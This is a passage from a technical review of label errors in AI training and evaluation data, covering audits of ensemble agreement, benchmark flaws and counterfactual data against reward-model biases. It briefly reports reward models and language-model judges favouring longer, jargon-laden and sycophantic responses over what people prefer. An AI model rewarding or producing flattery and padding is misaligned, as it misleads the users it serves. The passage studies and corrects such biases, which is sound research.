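The third step assumes that a whole group never makes the same mistake while trying to answer correctly. If every crowdworker prefers the padded answer that names Venus, NUTMEG treats that preference as correct for crowdworkers. The method can remove random errors from each group's labels, but it can't distinguish a mistake shared by the whole group from a difference in values.

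### A test for one truth or several

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) separate more sources of variation in labels: the item's difficulty, the annotator's general tendencies, momentary lapses and the annotator's interpretation of that particular item. They used a dataset with repeated judgments because one answer per person isn't enough to distinguish a lapse from a lasting difference in interpretation.

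The dataset, VariErr, covers 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators decided whether the first sentence of each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, the same four people judged whether each label and its explanation made sense, without being told whose they were. Chew and colleagues modelled the chance that judge k accepts labeller i's answer on item j as

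$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1-P(\text{accept})} = a + L_i + J_k + T_j + M_{ik}$$

The constant a sets the overall acceptance rate, and the other terms shift it for the labeller, the judge, the item and the combination of labeller and judge. The variance of each term measures how much it contributes.

| Source of variation | Variance | What a high value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.94 | Some items confuse everyone |
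| Judge | 1.16 | Some judges are stricter than others |
| Labeller | 0.02 | Some people's labels are less convincing to everyone |
| Labeller and judge together | 0.23 | Certain people understand items in the same way |

Annotators are probably aiming at a single correct answer if most of the variation comes from differences between items, but several coherent interpretations may exist if most of it comes from lasting differences between people. Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr is closer to the second case.

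The table supports that conclusion only weakly. Their formal criterion for several interpretations requires the variances for labellers and for labeller–judge combinations to be much larger than the variance for items, but here both are much smaller. The judges have the largest variance, but there were only four of them, so one unusually strict judge could have a large effect. The 16 combinations also include the four in which people judged their own labels. If people accept their own reasoning more readily, this would increase the variance for combinations even if no labeller and judge shared an interpretation.

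Another of their results fits the conclusion better. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of receiving a label that differed from the consensus, yet annotators were less likely to reject their own earlier labels on those items. This suggests people had coherent reasons for their minority views. But the researchers identified ambiguous items partly from the pattern of annotations, so the two findings are not entirely independent.

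Chew and colleagues warn that people can agree consistently because they learned from the same guidelines or rely on the same shortcut. Specialists and novices could also form separate clusters because only the specialists know the answer. Both problems apply to separate annotator pools, which have their own guidelines and may differ in expertise.

Repeated judgments and written reasons help identify lapses and lasting differences, but neither shows whether a lasting difference is an error. Anyone can check the length of each planet's year and find that the pool that chose Venus as the shortest is wrong, but no reference work can settle whether the question about gold and silver deserves a 53-word answer or a 356-word one.

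## Expert checks on a sample of the labels

In a gold-standard audit, experts check a random sample of items, whether or not the models disagree about them. Disagreement between two annotator pools draws attention to an item, but if every annotator and every model gives the same wrong answer, nobody has a reason to recheck the item. Random sampling can catch these shared errors. The share of wrong answers in the sample is an estimate of the share in the whole set.

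### How to audit unanimous answers

1. Run every ensemble member on a large set of items like those the ensemble will meet in use. Separate the items with unanimous answers from the rest. For a preference pair, the answer is unanimous if every reward model gives the same response the higher score.
2. Draw a random sample of the unanimous items. If people pick the items that look suspicious, they may find more errors, but they can no longer estimate a rate.
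3. Have at least two experts judge each item separately, without seeing the models' answers or the original labels. Mix in some items on which the models disagreed, so that an item's presence in the sample doesn't give away that the models were unanimous.
4. Let the experts settle their differences, then count the unanimous answers that they reject. This number divided by the number of items checked is the estimated rate of unanimous error.

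The experts work blind for the same reason as Ghanem's reviewers: a verdict they have already seen could sway their own.

### Why checking only disagreements misses shared errors

Shared errors cause no disagreement, so they never reach people who review only disagreements, however many or skilled those people are.

In the earlier example, three members are each 80% accurate, and a common cause misleads all of them on 10% of items. They disagree on 26.7% of items. If perfect experts review all of those, they correct the 3.0% of all items on which the majority was wrong, which is less than a quarter of the errors, and accuracy rises from 86.9% to 89.9%. The remaining errors, on 10.1% of items, are all cases where the members agreed on a wrong answer. If the experts had instead checked 300 of the unanimous answers, they would have found about 41 errors and learned that roughly one unanimous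 answer in seven is wrong.

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used four language models, with four prompts each, to check human labels in four datasets. The labels recorded whether a text was consistent with its source. Two of the researchers then judged every example on which the models' combined answer differed from the original label, without seeing the answer or the label. They concluded that between 6.2% and 21.2% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset.

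However, Nahum and colleagues accepted the original label unchecked where the models agreed with it. In the dataset with the most errors, they accepted 105 of 160 labels this way. If 5% of those were also wrong, the error rate would be 24.5% instead of 21.2%. Checking a random sample of the 105 would have shown whether such errors existed.

### When models have learned the wrong labels

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) found that this gap hid most of the errors in a large real dataset. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from tobacco litigation, each with one of 16 labels such as "letter", "memo" or "invoice". Its creators never published definitions of these categories, so the auditors wrote their own. Seven undergraduate volunteers then spent about two years checking every page. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, counting pages that fitted no category or more than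 one.

Researchers often try to find such errors automatically. One popular method, confident learning, trains a model on the dataset and flags labels that contradict the model's predicted probabilities. This assumes that most labels are right, so that the model learns the correct rule and the errors stand out.

Many of the label errors in RVL-CDIP were systematic. Of the pages the auditors moved out of "letter", 84% were memos, and of those they moved out of "invoice", 87% were budgets. A model trained on these labels learns to classify that kind of memo as a letter, so its prediction matches the wrong label.

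Larson and Leach applied confident learning to the 40,000 test pages, using 11 models. Their review had found 11.8% of those labels wrong or doubtful. Confident learning estimated the rate at 2.0% to 6.0%, depending on the model, and flagged only 10.5% to 22.8% of the bad labels, with the most accurate model flagging the smallest share. Even checking by hand every page where a model's prediction differed from the label would have found at most 38.4% of the bad labels.

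Some scans show only a notice that the image is not available online. Of the 494 pages with this notice, 375 had the label "advertisement". The researchers trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and all 45 predicted "advertisement" for all 54 such pages in the test set, including 11 that had a different label. A person would see the error at a glance, but comparing the classifiers' predictions would not have revealed it, because they were all the same.

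The human review had weaknesses too. The volunteers knew each page's label, because their task was to decide whether the page met the criteria for it. The project lead re-examined every label they rejected or doubted, but only a sample of those they accepted. Both features made the review more likely to miss wrong labels than to reject correct ones, so the true error rate by these criteria could be higher than 10.5%.

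### How many items to check

If a share p of unanimous answers is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If experts find no errors in 300 items, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The table gives the upper limit at the same confidence level for samples in which they find a few errors.

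| Unanimous answers checked | No errors found | 1 error found | 3 errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The size of the full set hardly matters, so a sample of 300 works as well for ten million answers as for ten thousand. But even if just 0.5% of an ensemble's unanimous answers are wrong, a sample of 300 has only a 22% chance of containing no errors. A developer who needs to show that the error rate is below 1% should therefore plan for a larger sample.

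If two experts each spent 10 minutes on every item, checking 300 items would take 100 hours of expert time. At the $250 an hour that *Multimodal RewardBench* offered its experts, this would cost $25,000, and a sample of 3,000 would cost $250,000. Auditing an error rate of one in a thousand is therefore expensive, but a few dozen items are enough to discover that one unanimous answer in seven is wrong.

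A random sample can also miss an error that affects few items. If the ensemble always fails on a type of question that makes up 0.2% of unanimous answers, a random sample of 300 has a 55% chance of including none of that type. Developers can take separate samples from groups they suspect, such as very long responses, and weight each group's error rate by its share of all unanimous answers. Error rates can differ widely between groups. In RVL-CDIP, 31.3% of the "letter" labels were wrong, compared with 1.5% of the "resume" labels.

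These calculations account only for chance in drawing the sample. Before the full review, Larson and colleagues had checked 1,000 training pages from each of the 16 categories and put the error rate at 8.1%, not counting pages that fitted several categories. The full review found 9.0% in the training pages, so the sample came within one percentage point with 5% of the work. But the difference is about twice the margin of sampling error. Larson and Leach suggest that people who review a whole category see more borderline pages and notice patterns that a sample doesn't show.

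### Adjudicated labels for eye disease

Experts make mistakes too. Adjudication, in which experts who disagree discuss the case until they reach a verdict, can reduce them. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) measured how much adjudication changes the grades for diabetic retinopathy in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*. Diabetic retinopathy is a complication of diabetes that can cause vision loss. It is visible in photographs of the back of the eye, often as microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels.

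Three retina specialists separately graded 1,813 usable photographs on a five-point scale from no disease to the most severe form. They then discussed every image on which they had disagreed, and concluded that 210 images showed moderate or worse disease. Individually, the specialists had missed 18 to 26% of these cases, and their majority vote had missed 25, or 11.9%.

Adding more votes did not have the same effect as discussion. Three general ophthalmologists also graded the images, and the majority vote of all six doctors missed 32 of the 210 cases. This comparison favours the specialists, since the final verdict was their own, but the result fits the earlier examples in which most people find the same items hard.

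Adjudication, like any review of disagreements, misses errors that all the graders share. If all three specialists wrongly graded an image as healthy, they didn't discuss it, and the wrong grade became the gold label. The 11.9% therefore measures how often discussion overturned a majority's verdict on diseased eyes, and it excludes unanimous errors.

Krause and colleagues developed a better model using few adjudicated images. They trained ten neural networks on more than 1.6 million images whose grades had not been adjudicated, and combined the networks' predictions. They adjudicated another 3,737 images, equal to 0.22% of the training set, and used these to choose settings such as image resolution.

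Higher image resolution improved accuracy more when the model was tested against adjudicated grades than against the specialists' majority grades. An earlier model used images so coarse that a microaneurysm could be smaller than a pixel. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a healthy one. Higher resolution improved the AUC for mild or worse disease by only about 1% when measured against the majority grades, but raised it from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the adjudicated grades. A developer who relied on the majority grades might have concluded that sharper images weren't worth the extra computation.

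For moderate or worse disease, AUC rose from 0.942 in the earlier model to 0.986 in the final one. We can't attribute all of this gain to adjudication, because the final model also had more training data and a newer architecture. The results also don't include how often the ten networks were wrong together, so we don't know whether their shared error fell.

### Correcting an estimate with a few gold labels

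An audit sample can also correct cheap automated measurements. Suppose that an ensemble marks thousands of responses as right or wrong and experts mark a random few hundred of them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method for combining the two. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate as

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} g \;+\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{labelled}} (Z - \lambda g)$$

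Here Z is the expert's verdict (1 for right, 0 for wrong), g is the ensemble's verdict, L is the number of items with an expert verdict, and U is the number without one. The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the ensemble.

With λ = 1, the method subtracts the bias measured in the sample from the ensemble's average. If the ensemble approves 82% of the unlabelled responses and 84% of the expert sample, while the experts approve 71% of that sample, the ensemble's approval rate is 13 points too high. The estimate is 82 − 13 = 69%. The experts' own figure of 71% is slightly too high because their sample happened to contain a larger share of responses that the ensemble approves.

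The ensemble's bias cancels because λg enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For any fixed λ, the estimate averages to the true rate over many samples, however wrong the ensemble is. This holds only if the experts check a random sample of all the responses. If they check only disagreements, the correction won't include the unanimous errors.

How much the ensemble helps depends on the correlation ρ between its verdicts and the experts'. With plenty of unlabelled items and the best choice of λ, L gold labels give as precise an estimate as L/(1 − ρ²) gold labels would on their own. For example, 300 gold labels give the precision of 400 at a correlation of 0.5, and of about 1,600 at 0.9.

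A judge cannot achieve correlations that high when it evaluates a model at least as good as itself. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that no such correction can then reduce the number of gold labels needed by more than half.

A yes/no example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose the judge answers each question itself and marks the model right whenever their answers match. If the judge is no more accurate than the model, it is wrong at least half the time when their answers differ, so its objections identify the model's mistakes no better than a coin toss would.

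| Judge and model, both 90% accurate | Both wrong on | 300 gold labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1% of questions | 492 |
| Shared errors | 5% of questions | 374 |

If the judge and the model under test make independent errors, the value rises towards 600 as both approach perfect accuracy. Shared errors lower it because the judge approves the answers that both get wrong. An ensemble judge that shares many errors with the model under test therefore saves little expert work, although the corrected estimate remains unbiased.

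### Retraining and recalibrating

Correcting 300 labels hardly changes a dataset of 100,000. The corrections are more useful if they reveal a systematic cause of the errors, such as a misleading line in the guideline, because developers can then fix every label it affected.

Errors that follow a rule also do more damage than random ones. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) replaced a fifth of a model's training labels with wrong ones. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points when they chose the wrong labels at random and by 7.4 points when they always used the option that models most often confuse with the right one. Each figure comes from a single run, on data that a language model wrote and labelled.

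Larson and Leach retrained classifiers after correcting the labels in RVL-CDIP and removing pages that fitted no category. One simple classifier, which used image features from a pretrained network called SigLIP, improved from 93.4% to 95.6% accuracy on the corrected test pages and from 87.7% to 95.6% on 1,002 documents from other sources. A classifier that read only the text gained much less on those documents, from 84.6% to 85.7%. These are again single runs. They show that better labels improved the models, but not whether the models' remaining errors became less correlated.

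Nahum and colleagues tried a cheaper check without experts. They removed or reversed training labels that their language models confidently contradicted, which improved fine-tuned models by up to 4%. This method can't correct mistakes that the language models share with the annotators.

A developer who can't retrain the ensemble can still change how much people trust it. If an audit finds that 14% of unanimous answers are wrong, people should treat unanimity as about 86% reliable, even if a calculation that assumes independent errors gives 98.5%. Separate figures for different kinds of item are more useful than one overall figure. Unanimous answers to short factual questions may need no further check, while unanimous approval of very long responses may need one every time.

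*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses this idea to correct a judge's overall verdict. The method accounts for how often the judge approves right and wrong answers, and can use different rates for different kinds of response. In the simplest case, if a judge approves 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, an observed approval rate of 84% means that 80% of the answers are right.

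These corrections hold only for items like those in the audit. Eisenstein and colleagues found that RLHF can change a language model's outputs a great deal, so developers need to repeat the audit during and after training.

### When the auditors are wrong

The sample-size table assumes that experts recognise every wrong answer. If they notice only half, finding no errors in a sample of 300 bounds the true error rate at 2% instead of 1%. Two audits from 2026 suggest that experts can miss far more than half.

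SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems in which automated tests decide whether a model's code is correct. In 2024, three software engineers independently reviewed each candidate problem to remove those with faulty tests or descriptions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 problems, in which at least six engineers examined each problem and another team confirmed any flaw. The second review found serious flaws in 59.4% of these 138 problems. Some tests rejected correct code because they required a function name that wasn't in the problem description.

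OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its model o3 had not solved them consistently, so they are more likely to have flaws than the other 362. Even if none of the 362 had a flaw, about 16% of the whole set would be faulty. The audit was also more likely to find tests that are too strict, which make models fail, than tests that accept bad code, because it largely left out the problems that models passed. According to NeuronFeed, a news site, OpenAI has since found serious faults in about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement.

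The audit of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is even more relevant because an earlier check had used a random sample. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem before it was included. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, then had a random subsample reviewed again and found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on the page for *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version of June 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

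The gap between 5% and 42% is unlikely to be due to chance in sampling. If 42% of problems had errors that reviewers could recognise, the chance of finding errors in at most one of 20 sampled problems would be about 0.03%. The later review may have counted smaller faults, but the earlier reviewers probably also missed many errors. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and a reviewer who only reads a proposed solution may make the same mistake as its author.

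A developer can estimate how many errors auditors miss by planting known errors in the sample or by comparing two auditors who work separately. If one finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 8 in common, the second caught two thirds of the errors the first found. If the second also caught two thirds of the rest, the sample contains about 15 errors, one more than the 14 they found between them. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the size of animal populations. But if some errors are hard for both auditors, as with the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment, the true number is higher.

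Working blind doesn't by itself make auditors independent. In Khan and Misri's data, a language model wrote each message to fit an intended answer, and a second pass chose an answer without knowing the intended one. The researchers kept only the messages where the two answers matched. They point out that this filter can't remove mistakes that both passes make.

### Removing false alarms with two anchors

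Experts can also reject correct answers, which makes an ensemble's shared error look larger than it is. Suppose an ensemble made no unanimous errors, but an expert wrongly rejected 4% of its correct answers. In a sample of 300, the expert would report about 12 shared errors.

A second expert with the same failing would also reject about 12 answers. But if their mistakes were independent, both experts would reject the same answer only about once in every 600 answers. Rejection by both experts separately is therefore much stronger evidence of a real error.

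Afrin and Shihab prove the corresponding result for scores, which they write as before as q + c + u_j (true quality, shared error and individual error). An outside judgment, or anchor, has an error of its own, η, and gives the response q + η. The member's error measured against the anchor is

$$(q + c + u_j) - (q + \eta) = c + u_j - \eta$$

Every member's measured error now includes the same −η, so the anchor's mistake looks the same as a mistake that all the members share. If η is unrelated to the members' errors, it adds Var(η) to the apparent variance of the shared error. Like c, η does not affect disagreement between members.

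With two anchors, we measure the ensemble's average score R against each anchor separately, multiply the two results and average the products over many responses. If all the errors average zero and the anchors' errors are unrelated to each other and to the members' errors, then

$$E\big[(R - q - \eta_1)(R - q - \eta_2)\big] = \mathrm{Var}(R - q)$$

The terms containing η₁ and η₂ average out, leaving the true variance of the ensemble's error. The same calculation on pairs of members recovers the shared part. The table shows the effect for five members when the shared error, the individual errors and each anchor's error all have a variance of 1.

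| | True value | Measured with one anchor | Measured with two anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of shared error | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Error correlation | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Effective number of members | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

In simulations where the true variance of the ensemble's error was 0.625, Afrin and Shihab's estimates using two anchors were within 0.002 of that value, however noisy the anchors were. When they used only one anchor, the estimate was too high by about the variance of that anchor's error.

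They could not confirm the method on real data. Two AI anchors from different model families ranked answers to school mathematics problems somewhat similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.42, but on open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21. For mathematics they could also use the known answer as an anchor, but they had only 80 pairs of responses for estimating a guaranteed limit on the error variance. The allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, far larger than the typical estimate of 0.017. They calculated that a useful guarantee would need around 100,000 pairs.

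Mistakes that the anchors share can also distort the audit. If both anchors overrate the same responses, the audit counts their mistake as an error of the ensemble. But if the ensemble overrates those responses too, the mistakes cancel and the audit underestimates the shared error. For example, if two experts find padded answers as convincing as the reward models do, the audit will miss the ensemble's bias toward length.

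Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend combining anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact check of the answer and a judge from outside the ensemble. For the question about the planet with the shortest year, a developer could combine an expert's verdict with a lookup in a table of orbital periods. For eye disease, Krause and colleagues suggest adding optical coherence tomography, which produces cross-sectional images of the retina, because swelling is hard to judge from photographs alone.

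## Counterfactual and adversarial data

If an audit shows that every model in an ensemble overrates some feature, such as length, a developer can add training examples in which the worse answer has that feature. Developers create counterfactual data by choosing a feature in advance and editing a response to change it. They create adversarial data by searching for inputs on which the current model fails, whatever the reason.

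### How a cue becomes a shared error

A cue is a feature that helps predict the label without making an answer better. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for cues in 2,500 preference pairs from Skywork, a data collection used to train many of the best open reward models. When only one of the two responses was a list, annotators chose the list 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose that one 54.4% of the time.

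If nothing else distinguished the lists from the other responses, a reward model fitted to these choices would score a list ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64 points, higher. Every model trained on the same labels would learn a similar bonus. Lists sometimes do help readers, so part of the bonus may be justified, but the rest is an error that the models share. Training also makes the preference more consistent, because the models would rank the list higher every time two responses were otherwise equal, while the annotators chose it only about two times in three.

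Whether a cue such as length counts for or against a response can depend on the label source. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared three preference datasets for reward models that handle images as well as text. The chosen response was the longer one in 67.8% of pairs in the first dataset, 59.8% in the second and 31.5% in the third. An ensemble trained only on the first dataset would tend to reward length, while one trained only on the third would tend to penalise it.

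### How one edited pair breaks the link

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. One response gives the right time in 60 words and the other gives a wrong time in 20. The annotators prefer the right one, but a model trained on this pair could learn to favor either correct answers or longer ones. Now someone pads the wrong response to 160 words without adding information.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Better response | Longer response |
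|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 60 words | 20 words | Right answer | Right answer |
| Edited pair | 60 words | 160 words | Right answer | Wrong answer |

Bradley–Terry training changes the weight on a feature x in proportion to

$$(1 - P)\,(x_{\text{chosen}} - x_{\text{rejected}})$$

where P is the probability that the model currently gives to the annotators' choice. Take a model that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.8 points per 100 words. On the original pair, the right answer leads by 1.32 points and P is 79%, so the pair pushes the length weight up by 0.21 × 0.4 = 0.08 units. On the edited pair, the lead is only 0.2 points and P is 55%, so the pair pulls the weight down by 0.45 × 1.0 = 0.45 units. The edited pair has about five times the effect of the original, and both pairs raise the weight on being correct.

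Every ensemble member that trains on the edited pair receives the same correction, which shrinks their shared bias. In the score formulas, Var(c) falls and Var(u) stays about the same. Disagreement between the members therefore barely changes, so a developer needs an anchor to find out whether the method worked.

Too many edited pairs create the opposite bias. In 1,000 pairs like those in Skywork, the list wins 655 times and loses 345 times. Adding 310 edited pairs in which the list loses would balance the two counts. If 1,000 were added instead, the list would win 33% of the time, and every model would then learn to score lists lower.

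### Five biases in four reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features: length, structure (such as list formatting), jargon, sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). They used 100 questions for each feature. Most of the questions came from real users, but they generated all the sycophancy questions, because testing for sycophancy requires a user who has expressed an opinion.

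When a language model adds a feature like jargon to a response, it may also change other things, such as the tone. To limit this, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each response twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it, and compared the two rewritten versions. Both had been through the rewriter, so many of its side effects should cancel.

Three people judged each pair, and their majority choice served as the reference. Three of the researchers judged the pairs for vagueness, which involved technical questions, and Prolific workers in the United States and Britain judged the rest. The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were built on Gemma or Llama, but all four were trained on the Skywork labels.

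On average, the reward models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. Across the features, the amount by which two responses differed correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Three general-purpose language models used as judges chose the sycophantic version in about 75 to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

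To make training pairs, the researchers took Skywork pairs in which neither response showed the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected one. The chosen response kept its label as the better one. They then fine-tuned each reward model on 500 to 1,000 of these edited pairs per feature. For the structure and jargon features, they also added some ordinary conversations.

| Feature | Change in how often models chose the version with the feature (95% interval) | Change in how often models contradicted people (95% interval) |
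|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 points (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 points (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 points (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 points (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 points (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 points (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 points (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 points (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 points (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 points (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average conflict with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Fine-tuning on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 edited pairs for each, worked about as well as fine-tuning on each separately.

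Agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. For structure and sycophancy it may have worsened, which the researchers attribute to overcorrection. Before this training, the models chose lists about as often as people did and flattering responses less often, so training against these features moved them away from the human majority. Whether that is a fault depends on the standard the models are judged against, since a developer may well want a reward model that penalizes flattery more than Prolific workers do.

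Bharadwaj and colleagues did not measure error correlation. They averaged their figures over the four models, and an average conflict of 39.4% could mean that all four contradicted people on the same 39.4% of pairs or that all four never did so on the same pair. The same is true of the 32.5% after fine-tuning. Shared errors would be easy to measure with their design, because all four models scored the same pairs. For each feature, one could count the pairs on which every model contradicted the human majority, once before fine-tuning and once after.

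### Methods that don't need a list of cues

People can only edit cues they have thought of. Li and colleagues trained reward models for images on text alone, so the models could succeed only through shortcuts in the wording. Balancing the test pairs for length, the most obvious cue, made the models slightly less accurate, but they still did very well, so they must have been using other cues too. Li and colleagues argue that large datasets contain many shortcuts that people can't see.

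Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, avoid naming the cues by naming the qualities that matter instead. Their method, Crome, adds two kinds of training pair:

- A language model lists the qualities that a good answer to the question needs, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them, and the better version gets the label.
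- The method also attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. If both answers are about exercise and the question is about train tickets, neither is any use, however long or well formatted it is.

For a tie, the training penalty depends on the gap Δ between the two scores:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} + \ln\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}\right]$$

The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. A model that gives 0.8 points per 100 words would score an answer 1.6 points higher for being 200 words longer, which raises the penalty to 0.98. Training thus discourages the model from rewarding length, even though nobody specified that length was a problem.

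Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons between responses to different prompts. On RewardBench, a Gemma-2-9B model that compares two answers directly scored 81.2% with ordinary training, 82.5% with RRM and 87.8% with Crome. Most of the gain over RRM came from questions about safety and reasoning. Crome also did better on 21 of 23 tests that reworded the inputs or added irrelevant text. But a Crome model that scored each answer separately, as most reward models do, was 3.3 points less accurate than RRM on the hardest chat questions.

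The researchers also trained a version without ties, which was less robust than every version with them. Teaching a model what matters was therefore not enough to stop it from using irrelevant features. All these results are for accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on three base models but did not report how often the reward models failed on the same pairs.

Crome assumes that the link between quality and preference would stay the same with a different annotator, whereas the link between preference and spurious features might change. This assumption is reasonable for habits specific to one pool of annotators, but not for a mistake that every annotator makes. The language model that lists the qualities and writes the edits becomes a new common cause if the whole ensemble trains on its output. Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with the smaller Gemma-3-27B in this role lowered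 the RewardBench score from 87.8% to 85.2%, so the choice of editor affects what the reward models learn.

Other researchers change the training procedure instead of the data. Li and colleagues gave more weight to pairs that their text-only model got wrong, because the shortcut fails on those pairs. Average accuracy on datasets other than the one used for training rose from 68.1% to 78.5%. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also aims to reduce reliance on length and style, but cautions that results in practice will still depend on the quality of the preference data.

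### When models learn to recognise the edits

Editing data can introduce a cue that models learn instead of the intended task. In POVID, one of the image datasets that Li and colleagues studied, the rejected responses are correct answers with false details added. A reward model trained on POVID ranked every held-out POVID pair correctly. A model without access to the images ranked 99.5% correctly, even though judging a description's accuracy requires seeing the image. Both had apparently learned to recognize inserted details. On pairs from another dataset, the model trained with images was right only 47.8% of the time, slightly below chance.

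The same could happen if the edited response is always the rejected one, as in Bharadwaj and colleagues' training pairs, though their RewardBench scores suggest it did little general harm. Crome is less exposed to this problem because it makes some answers better and others worse, so a rewritten answer can be either the preferred or the rejected one.

### Earlier results with edited text

Counterfactual data has had mixed results in other language tasks. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowdworkers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones, and negative into positive, with as few changes as possible. They then trained a small neural network on the original reviews, the edited ones, or both.

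| Training data | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Edited reviews | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

In the original reviews, a film's genre helped predict whether the reviewer liked it. Even simple linear classifiers had picked up such patterns, so models of very different kinds can learn the same cue from the same labels. In the combined data, genre no longer predicted the reviewer's opinion.

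They also edited sentence pairs for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from the other. A network that read only the second sentence of each pair correctly classified 69% of the original pairs, which it could do only by exploiting the annotators' writing habits. After training on the combined data, it did little better than guessing.

The whole study cost $10,778, at 65 cents per edit. When two workers edited the same review, their changes overlapped by only about 25% on average. The editor therefore partly determines what a model learns from an edited example.

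Part of the improvement came from testing on the same kind of edits the training data contained. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compared models trained on the edited sentence pairs with models trained on a similar amount of ordinary data. The models trained on edited pairs did no better on other test sets, and did worse on some difficult examples.

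According to Bharadwaj and colleagues' summary of Joshi and He's *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021), edits that don't target a particular feature can fail because they are too similar to one another. A model may learn to notice the few words that editors usually change and ignore other words that also matter. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), Howard, Singer and colleagues used a language model to make larger, more varied edits. These improved the classification of reviews from both familiar and new sources, and in some settings worked better than human edits.

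None of these studies reported whether different models still made the same mistakes after training. They also used much smaller models than today's, and their tasks had clearer right answers than preference judgments do. Their main lesson for an ensemble is that a method will look better than it is if a developer tests it only on edited pairs like those in the training data.

### People who try to fool a model

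In adversarial collection, people write inputs while a model answers them, and earn extra for each input on which the model fails. Because they can see the model's answers, they can find weaknesses that nobody had thought of. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested the method by randomly assigning workers to try to fool the language model BERT, to try to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, or to write questions without a model. The workers wrote five questions about each short Wikipedia passage and marked the answers in the text.

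Workers earned 75 cents for each set of five questions, plus 15 cents for each question that fooled a model. Other workers checked about a fifth of the questions. The study involved 984 people, took seven months, and cost about $50,000.

The researchers then trained several models on equal numbers of questions of each kind. The table shows how often RoBERTa, a third language model, gave exactly the right answer after training on questions from the BERT part of the study.

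| Training questions | Tested on questions that fooled BERT | Tested on questions written without a model | Tested on an existing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that fooled BERT | 49.2% | 67.9% | 41.4% |
| Random selection of those written to fool BERT | 48.0% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| Those written without a model | 42.9% | 74.4% | 51.0% |

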